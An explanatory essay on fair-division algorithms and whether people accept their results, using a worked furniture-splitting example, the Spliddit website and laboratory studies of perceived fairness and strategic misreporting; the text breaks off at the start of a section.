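# Do people accept fair divisions computed for them by an algorithm?

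## What a fair-division algorithm promises, and what it means to accept its result

Fair division is the study of how to split things among people who value them differently. The things may be goods, such as an inheritance or the furniture in a shared flat, or burdens, such as rent and chores. The Polish mathematician Hugo Steinhaus began its rigorous study during the Second World War. Economists and political scientists soon took it up, and computer scientists later turned much of the theory into working algorithms. Each person gives the algorithm a valuation, a set of numbers for how much each item is worth to them. The algorithm returns an allocation, which specifies who gets what, and a theorem guarantees that the allocation meets an exact definition of fairness.

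Whether people accept the result is a separate question. Since at least 1984, when Menahem Yaari and Maya Bar-Hillel asked participants which allocations they found most just, experimenters have asked people to judge allocations with different fairness properties. These judgements often differ from the formal definitions of fairness. Identifying the differences requires stating the definitions, because the field has several and they can lead to different divisions of the same four pieces of furniture.

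### The definitions

G is the set of items, n is the number of people, Vᵢ is person i's valuation and Aᵢ is the share person i receives. Most practical systems treat valuations as additive: a bundle is worth the sum of the values of its items. Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues argue in *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* that this is practical because people find it hard to state a value for every combination of items (ten items make 1,023 combinations). But additive valuations can't represent items that are worth more together than separately. In *Indivisible Goods*, a set of Harvard lecture notes, Procaccia, Acharya and de Raaij (2026) give the example of a pair of socks, where either sock alone may be worth nothing while the pair is worth something.

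An allocation is proportional if each of the n people gets at least 1/n of the total value, by their own valuation:

Vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(G)/n for every person i.

It is envy-free if nobody, by their own valuation, prefers another person's share:

Vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(Aⱼ) for every pair i, j.

*Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (2025) credits proportionality to Steinhaus (1948) and envy-freeness to Foley (1967). With additive valuations, envy-freeness implies proportionality. If a person values her own share at least as much as each of the n shares, then n times its value is at least the value of everything, so she has at least 1/n of the total by her own valuation. With two people, proportionality also implies envy-freeness, because anyone who holds at least half the value leaves at most half to the other. This fails with three people, since someone can value her share at exactly a third of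 the total and still envy a neighbour whose share she values at half.

An allocation is equitable if everyone's share is worth the same number of points to its owner:

Vᵢ(Aᵢ) = Vⱼ(Aⱼ) for every pair i, j,

or, where the items do not permit that, as nearly the same as possible. The subscripts matter here. Envy-freeness compares two shares through one person's eyes, and equitability compares two people's totals. Hosseini, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Envy and Equitability Guarantees*, draw out a consequence: if one person doubles all their numbers, nobody's envy changes, but equitability can appear or vanish. That is why systems that compare totals make everyone spread the same number of points. The fixed total makes the comparison possible. It does not establish that a point means as much to one person as to another.

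An allocation A is Pareto optimal if no other allocation makes someone better off without making someone else worse off. Formally, there is no allocation B with Vᵢ(Bᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(Aᵢ) for everyone and a strict inequality for at least one person. Pareto optimality rules out waste but has little to do with fairness, since giving everything to one person is Pareto optimal if she wants every item. It should still be required alongside the fairness tests because, as Caragiannis and colleagues remark, an algorithm could achieve envy-freeness by giving nobody anything.

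Maximum Nash welfare, unlike these four, is a rule for choosing. It picks the allocation with the largest product

V₁(A₁) × V₂(A₂) × … × Vₙ(Aₙ).

The rule maximises the product of the values people place on their own shares. If one person gets nothing, the product is zero, so the rule protects people at the bottom more than a rule that maximises the sum, but less than one that maximises only the worst-off person's value. Doubling all of one person's valuations doubles the product for every allocation, so it does not change which one is chosen. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that with indivisible items the chosen allocation is always Pareto optimal and envy-free up to one item. The second property is weaker than envy-freeness because it allows one person to envy another's share, as long as removing a single item from that share would end the envy.

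### Ana and Ben

Ana and Ben are moving out of a flat and own four things jointly. Each spreads 100 points over them.

| | Sofa | Desk | Bike | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Ben | 30 | 30 | 25 | 15 |

There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to hand out four whole items to two people. Eight of them give Ana the sofa:

| Ana's share | Ana's points | Ben's share | Ben's points | Product |
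|---|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | 50 | desk, bike, lamp | 70 | 3,500 |
| sofa, lamp | 60 | desk, bike | 55 | 3,300 |
| sofa, bike | 70 | desk, lamp | 45 | 3,150 |
| sofa, desk | 70 | bike, lamp | 40 | 2,800 |
| sofa, bike, lamp | 80 | desk | 30 | 2,400 |
| sofa, desk, lamp | 80 | bike | 25 | 2,000 |
| sofa, desk, bike | 90 | lamp | 15 | 1,350 |
| everything | 100 | nothing | 0 | 0 |

In the other eight, Ben has the sofa and the product is at most 1,800. Maximum Nash welfare therefore selects the sofa-only split, in which Ana gets the sofa and Ben gets the rest.

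Giving Ana the sofa and Ben the other three items is proportional because each gets at least half of 100 by their own valuation. Ana has exactly 50 and Ben has 70. The division is also envy-free. Ana values Ben's items at 20 + 20 + 10 = 50, the same as her sofa, and a tie does not count as envy. Ben values the sofa at 30 and his own items at 70. Finally, the division is Pareto optimal. A better allocation would have to give Ana at least 50 and Ben at least 70, with at least one of them getting more. No other row leaves Ben with 70. If Ben has the sofa, Ana reaches 50 only by taking everything else, which leaves him with 30.

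Moving the lamp to Ana gives her the sofa and lamp, worth 60 points to her, and leaves Ben the desk and bike, worth 55 to him. Both totals are above 50. Ana values Ben's items at 40, and Ben values hers at 45, so neither envies the other. Any other allocation that gives Ana 60 or more leaves Ben with 45 at best, so this split is also Pareto optimal. This split and the previous one are the only envy-free allocations among the sixteen. The allocation in the fourth row of the table is not Pareto optimal, because it gives Ana the desk instead of the bike she gets in the third row, which leaves Ben five points worse off and Ana no better off.

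The two splits differ in equitability, with a gap of 20 points in one and 5 in the other. No allocation of whole items closes the gap entirely. (If the two could share the bike by the day, giving Ana the sofa and four ninths of the bike would put both at about 58.9.) But a small gap doesn't by itself make a split good. If Ana took the desk and bike for 40 points and Ben the sofa and lamp for 45, the gap would also be 5, but both would do worse than under the split that gives Ana the sofa and lamp.

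The product rule chooses the more lopsided of the two good splits because it weighs proportional changes. Giving Ana the lamp would raise her total by a fifth, from 50 to 60, but cut Ben's by slightly more than a fifth, from 70 to 55, so the product would fall. Someone who looks at what each person ends up with, however, sees that Ana has one item and the lowest score that proportionality allows, while Ben has three items and 20 points above that minimum.

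Some theorists share that reaction. *Almost Envy-Freeness with General Valuations* (2017) gives a two-person, three-item example in which maximum Nash welfare leaves one person with a single item, and recommends the leximin rule instead, which makes the worst-off person as well off as possible, then the next worst-off, and so on. For Ana and Ben, leximin selects the sofa-and-lamp split, because the lower score is then 55 rather than 50. In *Equitable Allocations of Indivisible Goods*, Freeman, Sikdar and colleagues (2019) cite an earlier laboratory study in which groups settled on equitable outcomes far more often than on envy-free ones.

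### Spliddit

Much of the evidence about real disputes comes from one website, Spliddit. Ariel Procaccia, then a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his student Jonathan Goldman opened it on 4 November 2014. Until then, the public had had access to fair-division theory through little more than a couple of online calculators. Spliddit had almost 20,000 visitors in its first week, according to Goldman and Procaccia's *Spliddit* (2014).

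The site began with three services. For rent, each housemate entered a value for every room, with the values adding up to the total rent. The algorithm then assigned the rooms and set their prices so that each person's value minus price was at least as high for their own room as for any other (if i gets room j, then Vᵢⱼ − pⱼ ≥ Vᵢₖ − pₖ for every room k). Because the rooms have prices, an envy-free division always exists, which is not true of furniture. For credit on a joint project, each of at least four people said how the others should divide the credit among themselves, and a person's report did not affect their own share. Six months after the launch, the team added chores, with a guarantee of equitability and Pareto optimality, and cab fares for passengers who get out at different places.

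In the service for goods, which Ana and Ben would use, each person spread 1,000 points over the items. The first algorithm looked for an envy-free allocation. If there was none, it looked for a proportional one, and failing that, one that gave everybody their maximin share, which is the most a person could secure by splitting the items into one pile per person and receiving the worst pile. Among the allocations that met the strongest of these criteria it could satisfy, it chose the one with the highest total points.

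In January 2016, a user with three brothers and about thirty pieces of inherited furniture tried the site's demonstration version and wrote to the team about an odd result. With three people, five items and 200 points on every item, the site had given three items to one person and one to each of the others. Caragiannis and colleagues explain that five equal items cannot be divided among three people without envy. Any split into three piles leaves some pile with at most one item, so the site met its maximin share guarantee by giving each person at least one. Every way of assigning the other two items gave the same total points. The product of the three people's points, however, is higher for a 2-2-1 split (400 × 400 × 200 = 32 million) than for the 3-1-1 split (600 × 200 × 200 = 24 million). Maximum Nash welfare, which maximizes this product, went live on the site on 24 May 2016.

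By 2017, more than 100,000 people had used Spliddit on over 35,000 problems, more than 25,000 of them about rent (Shah 2017, *Making the World Fairer*). It stopped working in 2022. Soroush Ebadian and Nisarg Shah, who had joined the team as a graduate student, revived it in 2024 with what Procaccia calls a vastly improved algorithm for chores.

The site advertised "provably fair solutions" and, as Chen, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) noted in *Mathematical Foundations for Social Computing*, "indisputable fairness guarantees". Its makers sometimes claimed more. Shah restates envy-freeness in rent as "everyone will be happy with what they receive". In Science News Explores' *This computer scientist uses math to help people be treated fairly*, Procaccia says the aim is a division in which each roommate "feels they got the best deal", and adds that one can prove this is always possible. The theorem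 proves only the inequality about value minus price, and no theorem shows how the roommates will feel.

Procaccia was more guarded when he spoke to the university's press writer on the day of the launch. He said he hoped people would find the solutions about right, and that he would count it a big win if 50 or 60 percent of users actually used them. He also granted that heirs dividing things of sentimental value might not all be satisfied (Spice, 2014, *Carnegie Mellon Project Uses "Provably Fair" Methods To Help People Split Rent*). In a later paper on rent, Procaccia, Kobi Gal, Moshik Mash and Yair Zick went further, writing that envy-freeness by itself is "insufficient to guarantee outcomes that people view as intuitive and acceptable".

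Goldman and Procaccia saw from the start that Spliddit would be useful to researchers because its users entered values for rooms they were going to live in and heirlooms they stood to lose. In a typical laboratory experiment, the goods are tokens, and the experimenter pays each participant the value of the tokens they end up with. Participants care how much money the others make but not which tokens the others hold, so envy in the technical sense barely arises.

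### From criterion to compliance

Those statements about Spliddit run together five things that come apart.

Whether a division meets a fairness criterion can be calculated from the reported valuations. Perceived fairness is how fair the people concerned say the outcome is, usually on a rating scale. Satisfaction is how content a person is with what they got. Acceptance is agreeing to the outcome when one is free to refuse or change it, and compliance is carrying it out afterwards. When Procaccia spoke of users who "actually use" a solution, he meant something close to compliance, which is hard to observe through a website. The site's records can show that a group asked for a division of the furniture, but not whether they followed it.

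Suppose the algorithm returns the sofa-only split. It passes every test above except equitability, but Ana, who can see both totals, still rates it unfair.

Suppose the algorithm returns the sofa-and-lamp split. Ben agrees that 60 against 55 is as even as the furniture allows and gives the split a high rating. But he is moving into a dark room and had been counting on the lamp, so he is unhappy with the result even though he thinks it is fair.

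Ana could be satisfied with the sofa-only split without accepting it. If she has no interest in totals, she may be pleased to have the sofa she wanted. But she may still refuse to confirm the split because she thinks Ben would give up the lamp if she held out for a day.

Finally, both accept the sofa-and-lamp split by confirming it, but on moving day Ben fails to comply and takes the lamp away in his van.

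An outcome can meet a later one of the five without meeting those before it. Ana and Ben might agree that she takes the desk and bike and he takes the sofa and lamp, an allocation that is neither envy-free, proportional nor Pareto optimal. They may still think it fair, like it, shake hands on it and load their vans accordingly. People also accept outcomes they think unfair when the alternative is another month of argument, so a high acceptance rate is weak evidence that people think the outcomes are fair.

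If Ana's numbers are accurate and her values really do add up, envy-freeness guarantees that she would not exchange her share for Ben's. It does not guarantee that she will accept the division. Both of Ana and Ben's good splits pass the same tests, so if the two of them would accept one and reject the other, the tests cannot be the explanation. The explanation would have to be something the algorithm never received: whether Ana compares her share with Ben's share or her total with his total, what each of them expected, what happens if they refuse, or whether they mind a computer deciding. Better mathematics cannot supply these facts, because they concern how two people respond to a result, and Ana and Ben gave their valuations before there was one. Caragiannis and colleagues expected that explaining the guaranteed properties to users would make them more likely to adopt the solutions. That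 may be so, but it is a prediction about behaviour and needs an experiment to test it.

The guarantee also depends on reports that may be slightly inaccurate. By Ana's reported values, with the sofa at 50, the two shares are worth the same to her. If the sofa is really worth 49 to her and the lamp 11, she prefers Ben's share by 51 to 49, though the allocation is still envy-free on the numbers she typed. If she had typed 49 and 11, the product rule would still have given her only the sofa (49 × 70 = 3,430, against 3,300), leaving her envious even though an envy-free split was available. At 47 and 13, she would get the lamp as well (3,290 against 3,300). Moving three points out of a hundred from the sofa to the lamp changes the result, and few people can value a used lamp that precisely.

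Ana may also move those three points on purpose. If she knows Ben's numbers and enters 47 and 13 when her true values are 50 and 10, she ends up with 60 points' worth of furniture instead of 50. Rent division has the same weakness. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Multi-Apartment Rent Division*, note that no method can be envy-free and also make honest reporting everyone's best strategy. Shah's partial answer is that roommates who do not know one another's preferences have a reason to be truthful, since only truthful reports ensure that they will not envy anyone. But roommates who have lived together for years often do know, and so do siblings dividing their parents' house.

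## Turning a dispute into items and numbers

Ana and Ben's dispute was given as four items and eight numbers. In practice, a mediator first has to list what there is to divide, settle who has a claim on it, and get each person to put a number on every item. The fairness theorems apply only after that, and they usually make several assumptions, none of which can be relied on: that everyone has an equal claim, that a bundle is worth the sum of its items, that everyone has the same total number of points to spread across the items, and that people report truthfully and consider only their own share.

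### What is on the list

Suppose whoever draws up the list enters "sofa and lamp" as one item. Ana now values the three items at 60, 20 and 20, and Ben at 45, 30 and 25. Maximum Nash welfare gives Ana the sofa and lamp, because 60 × 55 = 3,300 is the largest possible product of their points. When the lamp was listed separately, the same rule gave her only the sofa. Ben ends up with 55 points instead of 70, although neither of them has lied or changed their mind. Because the way items are grouped can change the division, Ana and Ben should both agree to the list before either enters a number.

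Items should sometimes be grouped. If the lamp screws onto the desk and is useless without it, a figure for the lamp alone means very little, and listing "desk with lamp" as a single item makes the additive assumption true again. Substitutes cause the opposite problem, because someone who needs one bicycle will value a second one less. *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice* (Kyropoulou, Ortega and Segal-Halevi, 2022) describes an experiment that Dupuis-Roy and Gosselin reported in *An Empirical Evaluation of Fair-Division Algorithms*, which compared five division procedures with the allocations that scored highest on mutual satisfaction. The procedures' results left people rather dissatisfied, which Dupuis-Roy and Gosselin blamed on non-additive values and preferences that fluctuate over time. A mediator can't ask about every combination, but can ask about the two or three pairs that plausibly belong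 together.

### Who has a claim

Proportionality assumes that everyone has an equal claim to every item. Suppose Ana says the bike was hers before Ben moved in, and Ben says they had agreed to share it. If the bike is joint property, the product rule gives Ana the sofa and Ben the rest, for 50 and 70 points. If it is Ana's, it comes off the list and the rule still gives her the sofa and Ben the rest, so she has 70 points and he has 45. The dispute over the bike is worth 25 points to Ben, while the choice between the two good splits was worth only 15. Valuations can't settle that dispute, because it is about what happened and what they agreed.

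People tend to settle such questions in their own favour. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes an experiment by Messick and Sentis in which one person had worked seven hours for $25 and another had worked ten. Participants thought $35.24 was fair pay for the ten hours when they imagined having worked them themselves, but $30.29 when the other person had.

Their own experiment tested for this bias in a mock lawsuit. Ninety-eight business students formed 49 pairs, and one student in each pair played a plaintiff suing the other for $100,000 after a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony. Before bargaining, each guessed what a real judge had awarded from that testimony. Close guesses earned a reward, so nobody had a reason to exaggerate. The pair then had thirty minutes to settle, and each student paid $5,000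 in legal fees for every five minutes without agreement. If they failed to settle, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

Among pairs given no extra instruction, plaintiffs expected on average $21,783 more than defendants did, and 35 percent failed to settle. The other half of the pairs were also told to think about the weaknesses in their own case and write them down. Among them, the gap was $4,676, only 4 percent failed to settle, and legal costs were half as high. Across the whole experiment, the two guesses differed by $6,562 on average in pairs that settled and by $41,800 in pairs that did not. In the team's earlier work, simply warning people about the bias had no effect. Participants who learned of it expected to see it in their opponent but thought themselves immune.

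Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, found that the more self-serving the two sides' ideas of a fair outcome were, the longer their simulated strikes lasted. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, trace the bias to selective evaluation of information, and also found it in negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Stark and Milyavsky note, in a study of 468 law students, that even lawyers and law students on average make self-serving judgements of fairness when they represent a side.

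So a mediator that asks Ana and Ben what fraction of the furniture each deserves should expect the fractions to add up to more than one. Spliddit's credit service avoids this problem by never asking people about themselves, but that doesn't work for a pair. *Fairness and efficiency in a subjective claims problem* reports an experiment in which each of three partners states how much everyone, themselves included, should get of a fixed sum, and compares procedures for turning these conflicting statements into a division. This works for money that people earned together, where a claim is a share of a sum, but not for the dispute over the bike. Ana says she owns all of it and Ben says she owns half, so an average would give her three quarters, which is wrong on either account. Even when the facts are clear, people may disagree about whether need or effort should increase a claim, which is a question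 for the fairness rule.

### Ways of asking for numbers

Spliddit uses two kinds of form, which Lee and Baykal describe in detail in *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions*. For goods, credit and rent, each person moves sliders whose values must add up to a fixed total. Raising the value of the sofa means lowering the value of something else, so people have to make trade-offs. The fixed total also hides how much they care overall, because someone who would be content with anything and someone who badly wants everything must both assign exactly 1,000 points.

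The form for chores shows one baseline task against each of the others. The user picks the task they would rather do and enters a multiplier, the number of times they would do it to avoid doing the other once. The user doesn't have to make the numbers add up to a fixed total, and questions like "how many times would you cook to get out of dusting?" feel natural. But small differences in the answer matter a great deal. Suppose a household's only chores are cooking seven times a week and dusting once. If a person says she would cook twice rather than dust once, her week's work equals 7 + 2 = 9 cooking sessions, and dusting is 22 percent of it. If she says ten times, the total is 17 and dusting is 59 percent. She may have meant no more than "I hate dusting" in both cases, but in the second the algorithm will treat whoever does her dusting as having taken more than half of her load.

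In sealed bidding, each person names a price or a number of points for an item without seeing anyone else's figures, and the highest bidder takes the item and compensates the others. Money gives everyone a common unit, but a money bid reflects how much a person can spend as well as how much they want the item.

Ranking is easier than any of these, but it doesn't record how much more a person values one item than another, which the product rule needs. Ana ranks the sofa first, the desk and bike equal second, and the lamp last. That ranking fits her actual numbers (50, 20, 20, 10), for which the rule gives her the sofa alone. It also fits 40, 25, 25, 10, for which the rule gives her the sofa and the bike (65 × 45 = 2,925, against 2,800 for the sofa alone).

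A conversation can bring out things that none of these forms has a box for, such as why somebody wants the lamp or that the lamp and desk go together. But the rule still needs numbers, so the human mediator or language model conducting the conversation has to turn "I'd quite like the lamp" into a 10 or a 20. That choice can decide who gets the lamp, and the person who asked for it may never see the choice being made.

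### Fifty-five people and Spliddit

Lee and Baykal tested what happens when ordinary people fill in these forms. They ran 23 sessions at Carnegie Mellon University in November and December 2015 and dropped three because of a website glitch, absent participants or input errors. The remaining 20 sessions had 55 participants, few of whom knew one another. In each session, a group of two to five people divided one thing.

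| What they divided | Sessions | People | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 5 | 12 | An imagined flat from a real listing, at $1,009 to $2,599 |
| Chores | 5 | 11 | An imagined week of cooking, dishes, rubbish and dusting |
| Goods | 8 | 24 | Real sweets, chocolate, crisps and popcorn |
| Credit | 2 | 8 | A real $10 prize for a game of twenty questions |

In about half of the sessions, the group discussed its preferences first. Everyone then entered their numbers alone, saw the result, and rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that their own assignment was fair and that the result for the group was fair. A ten- to fifteen-minute interview followed.

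Participants rated their own outcome 5.04 on average and the group's 4.95. Thirty percent rated their own outcome 4 or below, and 36 percent rated the group's 4 or below. Lee and Baykal describe these people as finding the result less than fair, but 4 is the middle of the scale, so some of them may have had no view. The study had no comparison group, so the figures alone do not show whether Spliddit did worse than another method would have with the same snacks. In a second study by Lee and Baykal, discussion got higher ratings than Spliddit. The interviews are more informative because participants gave their reasons.

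All of them used some shortcut to turn feelings into numbers. Some ranked the options and then assigned numbers in proportion. Others started from an even split, say 250 points for each of four snacks, and adjusted from there. Psychologists call this anchoring and adjustment, in which people start from a convenient figure and usually do not move far enough from it. Two people who want the chocolate equally can therefore give it different numbers if one starts from an even split and the other from a ranking.

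The chore form also anchored people's answers to a baseline task, which the website picked at random. One participant who hated washing dishes said she hardly ever chose it when it came up. Another thought the calculation was fair but the process was not, since he was always comparing things with dishwashing. When somebody loathes the baseline task, that affects every multiplier they give. Some people also expressed a strong preference through an extreme multiplier, as in the cooking and dusting sums above, and this skewed the outcome for the whole group.

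Some participants did not simply report how much they valued each item. They chose numbers to raise their chance of getting what they most wanted, to avoid competing for popular items, or to help somebody else. These inputs often failed to achieve what participants intended because the result depended on numbers they could not see. The site also had no proper way to express altruism, though participants said they wanted to make room for someone who felt more strongly, for older people, or for a housemate short of money. One wanted to know the reasons for the others' preferences so that he could compromise. The fixed total treated everyone as caring equally, but some participants said they cared little and would gladly have entered a lower total.

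About two thirds of the participants also thought that a fair result should be visibly equal, with similar amounts of money or the same number of tasks, even when everybody had got what they asked for. One was pleased with her result but would not call it fair, because she had got more than the others. About a third called their result fair because it matched what they had put in, and nine people weighed both equality and what they had put in. Better forms would not satisfy the people who wanted visibly equal results, because they had understood the question and disagreed with the standard.

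Nine people thought the site fairer than discussion because a computer has no interest of its own, and fourteen valued it as a buffer in an awkward situation. One of them said that "nobody would wanna say someone did less work than another person", so private numbers might be more honest. Lee and Baykal warn against treating such counts as exact weights. They also did not vary the forms, so the study shows that anchoring and extreme multipliers occurred, but not how many of the low ratings these caused.

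### Can people report accurately enough?

Errors in reported preferences are hard to measure because nobody knows the true preferences. In the standard laboratory method, the experimenter sets the value of each token, so participants never face the difficulty of working out their own preferences. Budish and Kessler (2016), in *Can Agents “Report Their Types”?*, found a way round this at the Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, where students compete for places on courses.

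Wharton was considering a new mechanism called approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes. Roughly, every student gets nearly the same budget of artificial money, and a computer looks for course prices at which each student can buy the best schedule they can afford. The theory assumes that students can rank every possible schedule, and there may be hundreds of millions of them in a term. In practice, students enter limited data about their preferences, and the computer constructs a ranking from it.

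Budish and Kessler had MBA students enter their preferences over real courses, then asked them questions like "would you rather have schedule A or schedule B?", which people can answer fairly reliably. If a student picks B when the numbers they entered rank A higher, those numbers misstate the student's preferences. Budish and Kessler calculated fairness and efficiency once from the entered numbers and once from the choices, so they could tell how much the errors reduced each.

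The errors were common and harmful, though large ones were comparatively rare. Even so, the new mechanism beat Wharton's existing auction on every measure of efficiency and fairness, by margins that were modest but mostly statistically significant. Without the mistakes, the improvement would have been substantially larger. Students had no stake in their answers, which probably made them careless, but carelessness adds noise and makes an advantage harder to detect. In the journal version, *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?*, Budish and Kessler (2022) identify one pattern in the mistakes: students had more trouble reporting how much they preferred something than which of two things they preferred.

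Wharton adopted the mechanism in autumn 2013. The share of students who agreed that course allocation was fair rose from 28 percent in the last year of the auction to 65 percent in the first year of the new system. A before-and-after survey cannot rule out other causes for the rise, but the reporting errors at least did not make the system fail.

Spliddit asks for the kind of information that Wharton's students found harder to give, and Ana and Ben's example shows that a small error can affect the division. But Spliddit divides only a few items, so there is time to ask for the information more than once.

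### Misreporting on purpose

Ana could get the lamp by moving three points, but she needed Ben's exact numbers to know that three would be enough. Suppose instead she only has a hunch that she will get the sofa whatever happens. Points on the sofa then seem wasted to her, so she cuts it from 50 to 40, adds the ten points to the lamp, and reports 40, 20, 20, 20.

With these reported values, giving Ana only the sofa yields a product of 40 × 70 = 2,800. Giving her the sofa and the lamp yields 60 × 55 = 3,300, the highest of the sixteen possible divisions, so she gets both. Her share is now worth 60 points by her true values, up from 50, while Ben's has fallen from 70 to 55 by his. The division is envy-free by both the reported and the true values, so a check for envy would not reveal that she misreported hers.

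The trick depends on her not overdoing it, and on Ben not trying something similar:

| Ana reports (sofa, desk, bike, lamp) | Ben reports | Ana gets | Ana's true points | Ben's true points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 20, 20, 10 (true) | 30, 30, 25, 15 (true) | sofa | 50 | 70 |
| 40, 20, 20, 20 | 30, 30, 25, 15 (true) | sofa, lamp | 60 | 55 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 30, 30, 25, 15 (true) | bike, lamp | 30 | 60 |
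| 40, 20, 20, 20 | 30, 20, 20, 30 | sofa and either desk or bike (a tie) | 70 | 40 or 45 |

In the third row, Ana understates the sofa's value so much that the rule gives it to Ben. She gets 30 points and envies him. In the last row, Ben guesses that Ana wants the lamp and doubles his own figure for it. He keeps the lamp but loses either the desk or the bike, each of which is worth more to him. He envies Ana, even though the allocation is proportional and envy-free according to the numbers they entered.

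Laboratory participants behave much like this. Kyropoulou and colleagues studied cake-cutting, the division of a single thing, such as land, that people can cut anywhere, with 133 people in one experiment and 114 in another. They told participants which parts of the cake were worth points to them and paid them for the points they won. Participants therefore knew their own preferences, so any departure from the honest cut was either a tactic or a misunderstanding of the procedure. They divided each cake seven times with the same opponents, whose values they saw before the last two rounds. The opponents were computer players that always cut honestly in the first experiment and other participants in the second.

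People departed from the honest cut in 40 to 85 percent of cases, depending on the procedure. This broke the guarantees of some procedures more often than others. In cut-and-choose, where one person cuts and the other picks, envy arose in 7 percent of divisions against computer players and 4 percent among people. A cutter who divides the cake unevenly and misjudges what the other will take is left with the piece she likes less. For three people, the envy-free method is the Selfridge–Conway procedure. One person cuts three pieces that seem equal to her, the second trims his favourite until it ties with his next best, the third chooses first, and they share out the trimmings in a further round. It left envy in 29 percent of divisions against computer players and 16 percent among people. Two simpler three-person procedures, which guarantee only a proportional share, left envy in 49 and 64 percent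 of divisions against computer players, and 19 and 24 percent among people. The gap between these procedures and Selfridge–Conway is small among people, and it stops being statistically significant when the analysis treats each of the eight sessions as a single observation.

Participants often manipulated badly. In the two-person procedures, 70 to 76 percent of them made at least one move that was certain to hurt them. In a typical case, a cutter sees her partner take the right-hand piece and cuts further to the left next time. The partner takes the right-hand piece again, leaving her with a smaller piece than before. Teaching participants about their opponents made them more strategic over the rounds, but envy fell because their strategies also improved.

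*The Limitations of Fair Division* (Schneider and Krämer, 2004) found a sharper loss when people can see the other side's numbers and change their own. At the University of Konstanz, 119 participants divided a pen, a lighter and a mug, each priced at five German marks, with a fictitious partner. In the procedure most of them preferred, adjusted Knaster, each side spreads 100 points over the goods, the higher bidder takes each item, and whoever gets more points pays the other side half the difference. If one side bids 6, 67 and 27 and the other 5, 34 and 61, the first takes the pen and lighter for 73 points, the second takes the mug for 61, and the first pays compensation worth 6 points.

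Schneider and Krämer showed participants their partner's valuation, in some cases after the participants had written down their own. Of the twenty in that position under adjusted Knaster, 85 percent then changed their numbers. When they owed compensation and could refuse to pay it, 67 percent refused. Both sides would have received at least half of the money value in 75 percent of cases if the original numbers and payments had stood, but did so in only 18 percent when people could deviate. Under a second procedure with a different compensation rule, the share fell from 68 to 29 percent. Schneider and Krämer call this measure envy-freeness, though it counts money and not each person's own valuation. The design also encourages cheating, since the partner is imaginary and participants face no retaliation or shared life afterward. Still, it shows that much of the procedures' advantage depends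 on holding people to their first answers.

More structure seems to reduce the harm from misreporting without stopping it. In earlier experiments that Kyropoulou and colleagues review, simple auction-like bargaining often ended with no deal where one was possible. Under adjusted winner, a close relative of adjusted Knaster, people were just as willing to misreport, but the outcomes were much more efficient. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* quotes earlier researchers who concluded that the urge to misrepresent was too strong for honesty bonuses to work "at a reasonable relative cost".

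### Checks to build in

The list of items and the claims should come first, because every later number depends on them. Where a claim is in dispute, each person can write down the weaknesses in their own case before saying what they are owed. This worked for Babcock and colleagues, and it needs only one text box. A notice about bias would be easier to add, but it failed when they tried it.

Once people have entered their numbers, the system can check them by asking about simple choices. Ana's 50 for the sofa implies that she would be equally happy with the desk, bike and lamp together. The system can ask, "Would you swap the sofa for the other three?", and a firm no means that the sofa deserves more than 50. Such questions also catch items that are worth more together. For chores, they can test comparisons that nobody made directly. If someone would take out the rubbish three times, or dust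 six times, to avoid doing the dishes once, the answers imply that taking out the rubbish once is as bad as dusting twice. The system should ask whether that is right, and it could repeat a few questions with a different chore as the baseline.

The same approach would test a language model that learns a person's preferences through conversation. The model writes down the numbers it has inferred, the person chooses between pairs of bundles, and any mismatches show how far to trust the numbers.

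A designer can also rerun the rule with each figure changed by a few points. If the lamp goes to the other person when Ana's value for the sofa drops from 50 to 47, the system should ask again about the sofa and the lamp, and tell both people how close the result was. Small errors matter less when dividing rent, because prices can shift slightly, while a piece of furniture has to go to one person or the other.

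People sometimes enter inaccurate numbers to express something other than what an item is worth to them, and the system should give them another way to do so. If Ben wants Ana to have the lamp, a box for giving things up lets him say so without entering a zero that misstates its value to him. If somebody thinks each person should get two items regardless of the points, a separate question should ask what they consider fair.

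The main protection against deliberate misreporting is to collect each side's numbers privately and fix them before anyone sees the other side's. But Lee and Baykal's participants wanted to know each other's preferences so they could judge the result and compromise. A group can discuss its reasons first and then enter its numbers privately, though the discussion will reveal some of the information needed to misreport successfully. The system should not offer a preview, because if Ana could try different numbers and see how the furniture would be divided, she would find 40, 20, 20, 20 within a few minutes.

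## Choosing the fairness rule

Even if Ana and Ben have agreed on the list and entered their numbers honestly, the mediator still needs a rule, and that rule decides who gets the lamp. Maximum Nash welfare gives Ana only the sofa, while leximin gives her both the sofa and the lamp. One way to choose is to find out which rule people follow when they divide things themselves. Experiments on this go back to the 1980s, and in most of them people give envy-freeness much less weight than theorists do.

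### Two kinds of envy

In everyday speech, envy covers two complaints. Ana might tell Ben "I'd rather have your share than mine", which compares the two shares by her own valuation, or "you've done better than I have", which compares her total with his. Envy-freeness deals only with the first complaint. Equitability deals with the second, and so does leximin, which compares people's totals to find the worst-off person and help them.

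*Envy Freeness in Experimental Fair Division Problems* (Herreiner and Puppe, 2009) gives an example in which the two complaints conflict. Three people divide three goods and 5 units of money, and each unit of money is worth one point to everyone.

| | Good A | Good B | Good C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 45 | 35 | 20 |
| Person 2 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person 3 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

Suppose person 1 takes A, person 2 takes B and person 3 takes C, which they value at 45, 40 and 45 points. If the 5 units of money go to person 2, everyone has 45, but person 3 would rather have A, which is worth 50 to her. If the money goes to person 3, nobody prefers anyone else's share, but the totals are 45, 40 and 50. Whoever hands out the money has to decide whether equal totals or avoiding envy matters more.

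### What students chose on paper

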